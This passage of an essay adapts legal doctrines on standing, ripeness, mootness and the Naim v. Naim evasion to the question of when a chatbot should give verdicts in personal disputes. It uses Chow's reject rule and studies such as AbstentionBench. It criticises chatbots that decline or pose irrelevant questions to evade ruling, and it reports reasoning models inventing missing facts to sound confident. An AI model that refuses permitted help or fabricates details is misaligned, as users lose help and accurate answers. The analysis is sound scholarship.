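Mira would easily pass the standing test because she is £300 short, Tom's deduction caused the shortfall, and an order to pay would correct it. Her sister would fail at the first step because, however angry she is on Mira's behalf, she has suffered no loss of her own.

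The Court applied these rules in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its rules on mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. The justices held unanimously that the plaintiffs lacked standing. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the agency had not required them to do anything. The plaintiffs argued that if they couldn't sue, perhaps nobody could, and the Court answered that this would not give them standing. The relaxed rules stayed in force, and the justices never decided whether they were lawful.

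Courts have several reasons to turn such people away. Tigar, in *Judicial Power, the "Political Question Doctrine," and Foreign Relations*, links standing to the American system of trial, in which the two sides investigate and argue while the judge listens. People with something to lose have a reason to find every fact and argument in their favour. Standing also limits the courts' power, since without it anyone who disliked a policy could ask a judge to review it. And it leaves people in control of their own rights, so if Mira would rather give up £300 than lose a friend, her sister can't overrule her by suing.

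But having a stake doesn't guarantee a good argument. In *Chief Justice Roberts Advocates the Passive Virtues*, Dorf (2006) discusses a case then before the Supreme Court, in which a mother challenged a Kentucky school district for considering race when assigning pupils to schools. She had standing, but Dorf thought her lawyer's brief was extraordinarily weak. The justices gave half of her lawyer's thirty minutes of argument to the government's lawyer, who was on the same side.

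Judges can also use standing as a pretext. Levinson, in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, believes that conservative justices revived the doctrine largely to make some laws, including environmental ones, harder to enforce. If he is right, their use of the doctrine fails the swap test, because they would care less about injury when they liked the claim. Levinson doesn't try to prove this, and a proper test would compare cases with similar injuries but different politics.

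A court would not hear a woman who asked which of her neighbours was to blame for their divorce, because she would lack standing. A chatbot doesn't have that reason to turn her away, since her question doesn't force the neighbours to defend themselves and can't produce an order against them. But she has only heard some shouting through a wall and seen a suitcase in the hall, and anyone who knows so little should hesitate to blame either spouse. The neighbours also have an interest in not having a stranger's chatbot judge their marriage. These reasons for declining are separate from standing, and they may apply even when the asker has a stake. An old friend in whom both spouses have confided has no more standing than the neighbour, but she could give the chatbot far more information.

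The neighbour may also need help that doesn't require the chatbot to decide who ruined the marriage. For example, if the husband has asked her to write a statement for a custody hearing, the chatbot can tell her to describe only what she saw and heard.

### Are a chatbot's verdicts just advisory opinions?

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question that no live dispute requires it to settle. In 1793, with Britain and France at war, George Washington's government sent the Supreme Court justices a list of questions about American duties under treaties and international law, and they declined to answer. Federal courts still refuse such requests because the Constitution gives them power only over "cases" and "controversies". Standing is one of the rules that enforce this limit.

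One objection to using standing for chatbots at all is that the doctrine exists partly to stop courts from giving advisory opinions, and nearly all of a chatbot's verdicts are advisory. A chatbot can't sensibly refuse the neighbour on the grounds that its answer would only be advice, because its answer to Mira would only be advice too.

The objection is right about "you have no standing" as a ground for declining. Dorf notes that constitutional courts in Europe, and some American state courts, decide constitutional questions in the abstract. The American ban on advisory opinions is therefore a rule that only some courts follow, and judging doesn't require it.

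One worry behind the ban does apply to chatbots. A verdict on bare, invented facts can mislead someone whose real situation is messier. If Mira asks, "Can a flatmate keep someone's deposit?", the chatbot can describe the usual position, but she might take a general answer for a verdict on Tom. The chatbot can address this by adding a sentence about which facts would change the answer. Refusing to discuss hypothetical cases would be a mistake, because people often ask about them to avoid a quarrel, as when a tenant asks beforehand what happens if someone damages the kitchen.

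### When both sides agree to use the system

Things change when both sides have chosen the AI to decide. In arbitration, people agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute and to accept the result, which courts will usually enforce. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It started with construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and argue entirely in documents. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final award.

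An AI arbitrator is much closer to a court than a chatbot is. It receives both sides' documents, and its work leads to a verdict that binds them. It therefore has real jurisdiction, limited to what the parties agreed to submit. If a builder and a customer submit a dispute over an unpaid invoice, the arbitrator has no authority to decide whether the builder did a bad job on the customer's other house. Standing matters too, because only the parties to the agreement can use the process.

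That authority brings something close to a judge's duty to decide. The parties gave up a court hearing, or at least delayed it, in return for a decision. If the arbitrator declined because the case was difficult, they would have done so for nothing. But parties don't always understand what they have agreed to. Two construction firms with lawyers may well understand what they are choosing, while a customer who accepts an AI arbitrator on page nine of a phone contract probably doesn't.

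Mira and Tom could do something similar without a contract. They could join one conversation, each give an account, and ask for a verdict that they both promise to follow. The chatbot could then no longer decline on the ground that it has heard only one side. It still may not know who burned the worktop, but they have asked it to settle the matter, and it could propose a fair split of the cost if neither can prove anything.

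### *Naim v. Naim*

In the examples so far, the decision-maker either lacked authority or used it. But a court sometimes has clear authority to decide a case and looks for a way to avoid doing so. The American debate over whether courts may do this is largely about one case, which concerned a marriage.

Han Say Naim, a Chinese sailor, left his ship in Virginia in 1942. Ten years later, he married Ruby Elaine Lamberth, a white woman. They married in North Carolina because Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 forbade white people to marry anyone who was not white. The marriage soon failed, and she asked a Virginia court for an annulment or a divorce. According to *A Less than Perfect Union* (Lew, 2024), the judge found no evidence of the adultery she alleged and annulled the marriage because of the couple's races. Unlike a divorce, the annulment meant that the marriage had never legally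 existed, which ended Naim's chance of becoming an American citizen.

Naim appealed, and Virginia's highest court ruled against him in 1955. The judges found nothing in the Constitution to stop a state from preserving the "racial integrity" of its citizens (the opinion is excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*). A year earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Southern politicians were resisting that ruling, often by warning that mixed schools would lead to mixed marriages.

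Naim's lawyer, David Carliner, took the case to the Supreme Court. The justices could refuse to hear most cases, and in 1954 they had refused the case of Linnie Jackson, whom Alabama had convicted over her marriage to a white man. She went to prison. But Naim's case came as an appeal by right, which Congress required the Court to decide. The justices could dismiss it if it raised no substantial question of federal law, but a ban on marriage between races plainly raised one.

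The justices' private papers show how they avoided deciding Naim's appeal. Dorr (1998), in *Principled Expediency*, found a memo in which a law clerk advised Justice Harold Burton that it would be wise to "duck this question for a time". The clerk added that he didn't think the justices could honestly call Naim's claim insubstantial. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that he faced a conflict between "moral and technical legal considerations", with protecting *Brown* on the moral side and the duty to hear the appeal on the technical side. He also argued that the Court had in practice come to treat appeals as though it could choose which to hear.

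On November 4, 1955, the Supreme Court justices split five to four in favour of dismissing the appeal in *Naim v. Naim* (1955). A week later they split the same way, but seven of them then agreed to send the case back to Virginia instead. In an unsigned order, the Court wrote that the record was unclear about the couple's relationship to Virginia when they married and when they returned, and that this kept the constitutional question from reaching it in "clean-cut and concrete form".

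The Virginia judges replied that the record was clear enough and that they had no procedure for reopening the case. Carliner went back to the Supreme Court, which refused him by five votes to four in March 1956, saying that Virginia's answer left the case "devoid of a properly presented federal question". Chief Justice Earl Warren had a dissent drafted calling the dismissal "completely impermissible", but he never published it.

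The Court's ground seems to fail the truth test. Clerks for Warren and Justice William O. Douglas had concluded that every route through the case led to the constitutional question, so the supposed gap in the record didn't prevent an answer. Dorr finds some support for Frankfurter's side, because Carliner attacked the ban as a whole without directly challenging the racial theories Virginia used to justify it. That made it easier to argue that the issue was not ready, but Burton's clerk doubted that the omission made the question any less substantial. The incomplete record looks like a pretext, though outsiders can say so with confidence only because the memos survive.

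Lew suspects that the justices were also more willing to refuse to decide Naim's case because a marriage between a Chinese man and a white woman would win little public sympathy. That may be true of some of them, but the memos are mostly about *Brown*, and the Court had also avoided Jackson's case.

The ban remained law for another eleven years. In 1959, Virginia convicted Richard Loving, who was white, and Mildred Loving, who was not, of marrying each other. When they appealed, Virginia's highest court cited *Naim* against them. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967.

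### Bickel's defence and Gunther's reply

Alexander Bickel, a Yale law professor who had clerked for Frankfurter, defended this kind of silence in his 1961 essay "The Passive Virtues". These virtues are the techniques courts use to avoid ruling, such as standing, rules against deciding a dispute too early or too late, and the doctrine that some questions belong to politicians. Gerald Gunther, another law professor, answered him in 1964 with "The Subtle Vices of the 'Passive Virtues'". Bickel's case depends on four premises, and his critics don't reject all of them.

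Bickel starts from the view that a court must rule on principle if it rules at all. It may not uphold a law it believes to be unconstitutional just because striking it down would cause trouble. Gunther complains that Bickel doesn't take this requirement far enough.

Bickel also holds that a principled ruling can do great harm if it comes at a bad moment. Sunstein quotes Bickel's maxim in *The Supreme Court's Current Dilemma*: "No good society can be unprincipled; and no viable society can be principle-ridden." Bickel's model was Abraham Lincoln, who thought slavery deeply wrong but considered public opinion when choosing how and when to attack it. In 1955, a ruling for Naim might have strengthened resistance to *Brown*.

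But this was only a prediction. Carliner thought the ruling would endanger nothing, since the Court had already decided the school cases. Declining to rule was also risky. Virginia newspapers celebrated their judges' defiance as a first step in resisting desegregation, and Douglas's clerk warned that the Court would appear to be running away from its duty. Nobody can know which course would have hurt *Brown* more, but a judge who would rather avoid a fight has an obvious reason to believe that ruling would do harm.

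Bickel's argument also depends on silence being different from approval. When a court declines to rule, it neither strikes the law down nor upholds it, so it can condemn the law later without contradicting itself. As Dorf explains, Gunther answered that deciding not to decide is itself a decision, and a worse one because it is covert. The legal difference between silence and approval was even smaller in *Naim*, which was an appeal. Tigar points out that disposing of an appeal without a full hearing technically counts as a ruling on it, whereas the Court had long insisted that refusing to hear a discretionary case implies no view of who is right. The Virginia judges who later cited *Naim* treated it as a precedent. Bickel was right that the Court could still strike the law down later, as it did in *Loving*, but this didn't help people who wanted to marry in the meantime.

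Finally, Bickel assumes that the rules on whether to hear a case leave judges enough discretion to stay silent. Some of these rules come from the Constitution, but he thought others were matters of prudence that judges could apply as circumstances required. Gunther's attack is strongest here. Levinson recalls Gunther's gibe that Bickel believed in "100% principle", but only "20% of the time". If judges must follow principle when they decide a case but may bend the rules on whether to hear it, they can escape principle whenever it becomes awkward. Tigar goes further and denies that federal judges have any general discretion to refuse cases within their jurisdiction, which agrees with what Marshall wrote in *Cohens v. Virginia*.

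Bickel's argument works better when a court is free to choose its cases, as the Supreme Court now almost always is, because it can then refuse a case without giving a false reason. The Court had no such freedom in *Naim*, so it needed a pretext to avoid deciding. The justices could not have given their real reason, because announcing that the ban was probably unconstitutional but that the country was not ready to hear it would have come close to a ruling and provoked the fight they wanted to avoid. Bickel's method therefore often depends on concealment, and a decision-maker who has to conceal the reason for declining fails the openness test.

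Sunstein thinks the argument for silence is still unusually strong when a government might defy the courts. A court that avoids some confrontations may preserve its authority for others, although he adds that critics could fairly call this cowardice. A chatbot has no comparable excuse. Refusing to answer Mira may spare its developer some bad publicity, but it doesn't make the chatbot better able to help the next tenant.

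### Who gains when nobody rules

Because the Supreme Court didn't rule on Naim's appeal, the annulment stood. In general, when nobody rules on a dispute, the existing arrangement continues. Declining to rule therefore helps whoever benefits from that arrangement, whether or not they deserve to win, and even if the person who declines has no preference.

A refusal to decide usually favours whoever has the money, the house or the child at the time. Tom has Mira's £300, and if the chatbot tells her it would rather not take sides, he still has it. If the landlord had sent the £900 to Mira instead, the same answer would have favoured her.

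A court's refusal to hear a case can affect the outcome even when the court has an honest reason for refusing. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to let a taxpayer challenge a federal spending programme for mothers and infants, because her interest in the money was tiny and shared with every other taxpayer. A contributor to SCOTUSblog objects that nobody else could bring the challenge either, so the government would go on collecting and spending the money whether or not the programme was lawful. The refusal decided the programme's immediate future, even if the programme was a good one.

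A decision-maker can sometimes avoid the hardest question and still change the situation. The New Republic describes a 1999 case in which the Supreme Court of Israel had to judge physical coercion by the country's security service, which shook suspected terrorists violently and deprived them of sleep. The judges held that the service could not use such methods unless the legislature authorised them after a public debate, and left open whether the methods could ever be lawful. The American justices in *Naim* also avoided the deepest issue, but the Israeli judges recognised that the important choice was who should bear the burden of waiting, and they protected the suspects in the meantime.

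A chatbot can make that choice openly too. It might tell Mira, "If neither of you can show who burned the worktop, splitting the £300 equally seems fair. On that basis, Tom owes you £150 now." Tom then doesn't keep the whole sum merely because the landlord's payment reached him first. Who burned the worktop remains undecided, and he could still show later that Mira was responsible.

One refusal does little harm if Mira can ask someone else. A chatbot with millions of users could do more harm by declining every dispute about deposits. Landlords usually hold the deposit, and many can pay for other advice, so a policy that looks impartial would tend to help them against tenants who have nobody else to ask.

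This doesn't mean a chatbot should always rule. A wrong verdict could lead Mira to accuse an innocent friend, and the fact that silence helps Tom is not evidence that he burned the worktop. But wanting to stay neutral is not a sufficient reason to decline. A chatbot that declines for a better reason should still tell Mira that Tom will keep the money if she does nothing.

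## Missing facts and disputes that are not ready

A chatbot can be a suitable adviser on a dispute and still not know enough to rule on it. A missing fact justifies declining only if it could change the verdict and learning it is worth the delay. How the chatbot should respond depends on who has the fact.

### Who has the missing fact

The table lists four facts that Mira's chatbot might lack.

| Who has the fact | Example | What the chatbot should do |
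|---|---|---|
| The asker | Mira saw Tom put a hot pan on the worktop, but didn't mention it. | Ask her. |
| Someone else | The landlord photographed the kitchen every three months. | Tell her who has the evidence and what to ask for. |
| Nobody | Both of them cooked all week, and neither noticed the burn until they moved out. | Tell her the truth is probably lost, and suggest a fair way to settle. |
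| Nobody yet | The landlord is waiting for a quote and may refund part of the £300. | Rule on whatever the quote can't change, and tell her what to wait for. |

When the user can supply the missing fact, asking for it is nearly always better than declining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and who asks how much to give. The chatbot could truthfully say that it doesn't know the dog's weight, but if it asks, she can find out in a minute.

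People in a dispute often don't realise that something they know is relevant. "Do you have any more information?" leaves Mira to guess what matters. "Was the burn there when you left for your holiday?" is a better question because she can answer it without knowing why it matters.

If someone else has the fact, the chatbot should be equally specific. "Ask the landlord for the photographs from March and June" is far more useful than "you would need more evidence". A chatbot that can search the web should look up public facts itself, such as whether the rules on deposits changed last month. (Tom may know who burned the worktop too, but hearing from him is a matter of fairness as well as evidence.)

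When nobody can recover the fact, more questions only waste Mira's time. Courts use the burden of proof to decide such cases. A chatbot can tell her that she will probably never find out and propose a split. It should not treat a lost fact as one that may still turn up. If it tells her to come back when she knows who did it, and she can never know, Tom keeps the money for good.

Sometimes the chatbot has enough information, but the information conflicts. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a language model consider a factual question from several angles, such as history and fiction. If the answers clash, the model explains the conflict, and if every angle comes up empty, it says that it doesn't know. Distinguishing conflicting information from missing information is also useful in disputes. If Mira's tenancy agreement and a later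 email from the landlord say different things about damage, asking her for more documents may not address the contradiction. The chatbot should point it out and say which of the two documents probably counts.

### Ripeness

When a dispute depends on future facts, American courts ask whether it is ripe, meaning ready for a court to decide. The usual test comes from Justice Harlan's opinion in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967).

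Prescription drugs often have both a brand name and an established name, which is the same no matter who makes the drug. In 1962, Congress required manufacturers to print the established name prominently on their labels, at least half as large as the brand name. The Commissioner of Food and Drugs then issued a regulation requiring the established name to appear every time the brand name did. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before anyone had enforced the regulation, arguing that Congress had not given the Commissioner the power to issue it. The government replied that they had sued too early.

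Harlan wrote that a court must weigh two things:

- **Fitness.** Is the issue fit for a decision now, or would later events make it clearer?
- **Hardship.** How much would the parties suffer if the court made them wait?

The issue was fit for decision because both sides treated it as purely a question of what Congress had meant, and no later event would help answer it. The government suggested that the justification for the regulation might vary with circumstances, but it had not tried to defend the regulation on factual grounds, so the Court had no reason to wait for more facts. The regulation was also final and already in effect.

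The hardship was serious too. To comply, the companies had to change all their labels and advertisements, destroy printed stock and invest in new printing type. If they carried on as before, they risked criminal and civil penalties in an industry that depends on public confidence. The government's lawyers promised to use only civil remedies, but the Court didn't think this removed the hardship. It held that the dispute was ripe and sent it back to the appeals court to decide who was right about the labels.

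On the same day, the justices declined to decide a companion case about another of the agency's rules. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *Toilet Goods Ass'n v. Gardner, 387 U.S. 158 (1967)*, they were unsure how the agency would apply that rule. Waiting would also do little harm, because companies didn't have to change their main activities immediately and could challenge any penalty later.

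Suppose Leila asks a chatbot, "Will my brother be in the wrong if he sells the house?" Their mother left the house to him alone, after he promised her that Leila could live there until she finished her nursing course next June.

The chatbot can answer part of this question now. Whether the promise still matters after their mother's death doesn't depend on future events, so the chatbot can tell Leila that her brother has a serious moral obligation to keep it, and that the obligation ends in June. Other parts depend on what happens. He might sell in July, find a buyer who lets her stay, or pay for a room elsewhere. He might also lose his job and have no other way to pay his debts. The chatbot shouldn't call him a wrongdoer before it knows what happens, but it can give a conditional verdict.

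How much the chatbot should say also depends on the hardship of waiting. If he only remarked over dinner that he might sell one day, Leila loses little by waiting to see what he does. But suppose an estate agent is coming on Monday, and she has until Friday to accept a room near the hospital. Like the drug companies, she must either pay for something she may not need or risk a much worse loss later. The chatbot should give her its best provisional view and tell her which facts could overturn it. Even if it thinks he probably won't go through with the sale, it shouldn't hold back, for much the same reason that the government's promise didn't satisfy the Court.

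Courts have reasons for waiting that a chatbot mostly lacks. Harlan explained that the doctrine keeps judges out of abstract disagreements and protects agencies from interference before their decisions are final. A chatbot can't interfere with the brother's decision by talking to Leila, and it can revise its view whenever the facts change. Its advice is also most useful before the sale, when she can still remind him of the promise. "Let's wait and see" is therefore a weaker reason for a chatbot to decline than for a court. It becomes a pretext if the chatbot says it to Leila but would tell her brother, on the same facts, that he is free to sell.

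### Mootness

Mootness is like ripeness, except that a ruling would come too late rather than too early. In American law, a dispute is moot when a judgment can no longer make a practical difference to the people in it. In *DeFunis v. Odegaard* (1974), a student sued over his admission to a law school. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the school had provisionally admitted him and he was due to graduate within months whatever the Court decided, so the Court dismissed it.

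Several exceptions stop people from exploiting this rule. Defendants usually can't escape a ruling by pausing what they are doing until the case is dismissed. Courts may also hear disputes of a kind that tend to recur but end before a judge can rule on them. And a case can continue after the original problem has ended if it includes a claim for compensation.

Suppose Leila's brother sells the house in March, and she moves in with a friend and then asks whether he was wrong. Her question still matters, because he may owe her the rent she now pays and she may be deciding whether to forgive him. A chatbot shouldn't just say that the house is gone and that it would be healthier to look ahead, because its verdict can affect what she thinks and does even when no court order could help her. The question would also matter if he had instead taken the house off the market after she complained, because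 he could list it again next month.

A dispute between Leila and her brother is moot for a chatbot's purposes only if she no longer has a use for the answer, as might happen if he gave her the house. But the chatbot can't tell what she still cares about, so it shouldn't declare the matter moot for her. If it suspects the answer no longer matters, it can say so and answer anyway.

### Only material facts justify delay

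A chatbot should delay its verdict to wait for a missing fact, past or future, only if that fact could change the verdict. It can check by working out what the verdict would be under each plausible answer. For example, the size of a cleaner's bill matters if Mira agreed to pay half of it, but not if she agreed to pay a fixed £80.

A fact can matter to one question and not to another. If Tom burned the worktop, he should pay for it whether he was careless or did it on purpose. But if Mira asks whether he treated her badly, his intention may be the most important fact.

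An AI can easily evade a ruling by asking about immaterial facts, because the questions look like diligence. Suppose Mira asks a chatbot whether Tom was entitled to the £80. It asks whether she and Tom have argued about money before, then how she felt when the payment arrived. Neither answer would help settle the question, but because the chatbot never declined to rule, Mira has no refusal to object to. The Supreme Court's request for more facts in *Naim* worked in much the same way.

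To guard against this, a chatbot can say what depends on the answer to each question it asks. For example, it could ask, "Did you agree to a fixed sum or to half the bill? If it was half, Tom may have charged you too much." If it can't say what depends on the answer, it shouldn't ask the question.

This rule is still too broad, because some possibilities are material but very unlikely. For example, the landlord might have invented the burn. To decide which possibilities are worth pursuing, the chatbot has to consider how likely they are and how much time and effort asking would take.

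### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for when a pattern-recognition system, such as a machine that reads printed letters, should refuse to classify an item. The same reasoning applies to anyone who can rule on a dispute or decline to.

Let *p* be the probability that the likelier verdict is correct, *W* the cost of a wrong verdict and *D* the cost of declining. A correct verdict costs nothing. Ruling then costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, while declining costs *D* whatever the truth is. So it is better to rule when

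*p* > 1 − *D*/*W*.

If declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the confidence threshold for ruling is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a decision-maker doesn't need an exact probability to use the rule. Estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same verdict because both are above the threshold. This helps chatbots, whose estimates in a quarrel can only be rough.

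*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case. We need that version for disputes because Leila loses more from a refusal if she has to decide by Friday than if her brother is only daydreaming about a sale.

Raising the confidence threshold for a ruling prevents some mistakes, but *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that each extra refusal prevents fewer errors as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.75, a borderline verdict has a one in four chance of being wrong, so four extra refusals prevent about one error. At 0.95, preventing one error takes about twenty extra refusals, and about nineteen of the withheld verdicts would have been correct.

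### Ruling, declining or asking

Chow's rule compares ruling with declining, but a chatbot can also ask a question first. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Mira is right about the burn. Suppose also that a wrong verdict causes Mira and Tom 10 units of trouble, declining causes 2.5 and asking a question causes 1. The units are invented, so only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

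The chatbot could ask, "Did you cook in the flat during the last week?" There is a 0.6 chance that she says no, which would raise the probability that she is right to 0.95. (It stays below 1 because she may misremember.) There is a 0.4 chance that she says yes, which would lower it to 0.325. These figures are consistent with the starting probability of 0.7, since 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.7.

- **Rule now.** The chatbot rules for Mira and has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.
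- **Decline now.** The cost is 2.5. Chow's rule gives the same advice, because the threshold is 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75 and the chatbot is only 0.7 sure.
- **Ask first.** If Mira says no, the chatbot rules for her, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If she says yes, Tom is probably right, but the probability is only 0.675, so the chatbot declines at a cost of 2.5. The total is 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.3.

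Asking is therefore the best choice, though not by much. It would stop being worthwhile if the burden of the question exceeded 1.2, perhaps because Mira had to search months of old messages for the answer.

The best choice also changes with the cost of declining. In the table, the chatbot takes the cheaper option after each answer.

| Cost of declining | Rule now | Decline now | Ask first | Best choice |
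|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | Ask, then rule for whoever is probably right |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | Ask, then rule for Mira or decline |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Decline |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | Decline |

Declining becomes better than asking when the loss from declining falls below about 2.17. The loss might be that low if a free mediator could see Mira and Tom tomorrow. It is high if Mira has a deadline and nobody else to ask.

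The same arithmetic can also be used to decide which questions are worth asking. Suppose a question could only move the probability to 0.72 or 0.68. The chatbot would decline after either answer, so asking would only add 1 to the expected loss. And if there is a 1% chance that the landlord invented the burn, finding out could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, much less than the 1 that asking adds.

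The losses in this calculation should be those of the people in the dispute. Wrong verdicts can bring a developer complaints and bad publicity, while a user who leaves without an answer usually causes it no trouble. If the developer counts that user's loss as zero, the threshold rises to 1 and the chatbot should rule only when it is certain. It would then be applying Chow's rule correctly but to the wrong losses, and its caution would be hard to tell from evasion.

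*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities, too, contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. Separate thresholds make sense for a chatbot that has heard only Mira's side. Its estimate probably leans her way, so it could require more confidence to rule for her than against her.

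### Do language models notice missing facts?

A chatbot can't apply any of this unless it detects that a fact is missing. In June 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer when they can't support an answer. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama.

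The questions fall into six groups. Three of them resemble the kinds of missing fact in a dispute:

- **Underspecified context.** The question would have an answer if the asker supplied more detail, as with the dog's weight.
- **Answer unknown.** No further detail would help, because nobody has established the answer.
- **Stale.** The answer may have changed since the model's training.

The other groups are questions with false premises, subjective questions and questions whose intention is unclear. The researchers made underspecified maths and science problems by taking problems with answers and deleting everything before the final question.

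The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small Llama model labelled the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. In general, models coped with unknown answers and struggled with everything else. This pattern is unfortunate for disputes, because facts the asker could supply are the easiest to obtain.

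Larger models were hardly any better. Llama abstained about equally well with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers also followed the Tülu family of models through successive stages of training. Abstention improved in most groups but got worse on underspecified context, dropping sharply when the models learned from example answers. The researchers suspect that those examples included few questions with missing details.

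Reasoning models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, often through rewards for correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they came from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths. The written steps often expressed doubt, but the models then made up the missing details and gave a definite answer. The researchers think the rewards taught the models to sound definite. An instruction describing when to hold back improved abstention without causing many needless refusals.

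Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the 2025 scores don't show how current chatbots perform. But three studies from 2026 found that the problem persisted in newer open models and that training can reduce it.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (May 2026) read the written reasoning of two open models to compare how often the models noticed that a question lacked information with how often they abstained. A DeepSeek model noticed the problem in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. A Qwen model noticed it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. Both models therefore answered anyway in more than half of the cases where they noticed the problem.

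The researchers then trained the models to judge whether a question had an answer before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it didn't. Abstention rose to 88.5% for DeepSeek and 72.4% for Qwen, and both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap. But DeepSeek also began to refuse 7.6% of the questions it could have answered, and Qwen 5.3%, even though the training penalised a needless refusal more heavily than a wrong answer. Telling the untrained models to check for missing information raised abstention to 52.7% for DeepSeek and 65.8% for Qwen, with far fewer needless refusals.

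In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared reasoning models with people on answerable and unanswerable questions. They recruited 126 participants and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, even though the models' instructions warned that information might be missing. The models typically identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning afterwards.

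Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore rewarded models for stopping. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to recognise that something is missing, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10, rambles on to sentence 40 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that the models mostly just wrote less.

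Abstention improved by an average of 14.7%, according to the abstract, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 when the researchers simply penalised length. They trained only small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The newest study, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), trains a model with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c*, between 0 and 1, for falling back on a safe option such as "I don't know". An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* earns *p* on average, so the model should try only when *p* is greater than *c*. This is Chow's rule again, with *c* in place of 1 − *D*/*W*. The values of *D* and *W* in Mira's case would make *c* equal to 0.75.

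Setting this reward was not enough to produce the right behaviour. In a maze game, standard training with *c* at 0.3 or above soon produced a program that always took the safe option, and at 0.1 it almost never did. Once a model nearly always does the same thing, it rarely tries anything else that it could learn from. Arora and colleagues instead trained the model to maximise

(1 − *c*) log *S* + *c* log(1 − *E*),

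where *S* is the probability of success and *E* the probability of an error. The first logarithm falls without limit as *S* approaches zero, so a model that always declines comes under strong pressure to start trying again. The resulting rule is softer than Chow's. With *c* at 0.75, a model whose attempts succeed 70% of the time, and which can't tell the good ones from the bad, does best by trying in five cases out of six. Under Chow's rule it would never try.

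On problems from a mathematics competition, a model with 4 billion parameters made errors 79.1% of the time when it ignored the safe option and 8.9% of the time when *c* was 0.8, yet it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems. The researchers had trained it only on mathematics, but it also became more careful on AbstentionBench. The score there has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed and needless abstentions. The model's score rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, while a comparable model without this training scored 0.590. The user sets the level of caution with an instruction, such as to be careful and avoid guessing, so a chatbot could in principle be bolder when Leila has a deadline than when she has none.

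All three groups trained fairly small open models, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to the large commercial chatbots of late 2026. Disputes are also harder than these tests because a chatbot has to work out which missing facts matter. In many of the test questions, the researchers had deleted a fact that the answer depended on, so the model only had to notice the gap. Mira's story leaves out hundreds of facts, and only a few of them matter. Even a high score on AbstentionBench wouldn't show that a chatbot would ask her about those few, because the benchmark counts both a bare "I don't know" and a useful question as abstention.

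## When “it depends” is a real answer

A chatbot that can't obtain a missing fact can still tell Mira what each possibility would mean for her. Such a reply often opens with "it depends", and so do many evasions. "It depends" is a real answer, and introduces a conditional verdict, if the chatbot goes on to do three things:

- It names what the verdict depends on.
- It gives the verdict for each possibility.
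- It says how to find out which possibility holds, or admits that nobody can.

For example, the chatbot could tell Mira, "It depends on who burned the worktop. If Tom did, he owes you £300. If you did, he owes you nothing. The landlord's photographs may show when the burn appeared." A quick test is whether Mira would know the verdict without going back to the chatbot if somebody gave her the missing information. "It depends on the circumstances" fails this test because it doesn't tell her what she needs to find out.

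### What an answer rules out

*On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1984) offers a way to make this difference exact. It treats a question as a partition, which divides all the ways the world might be into groups that don't overlap. Each group contains the cases in which one particular answer is true.

Mira's quarrel combines two questions. The first is whether Tom was entitled to the £80. The second is how much he owes her for the burn, which is £300 if he caused it, £150 if a guest did, and nothing if she did. There are six possible combinations of answers, and establishing which one is correct would settle the whole quarrel.

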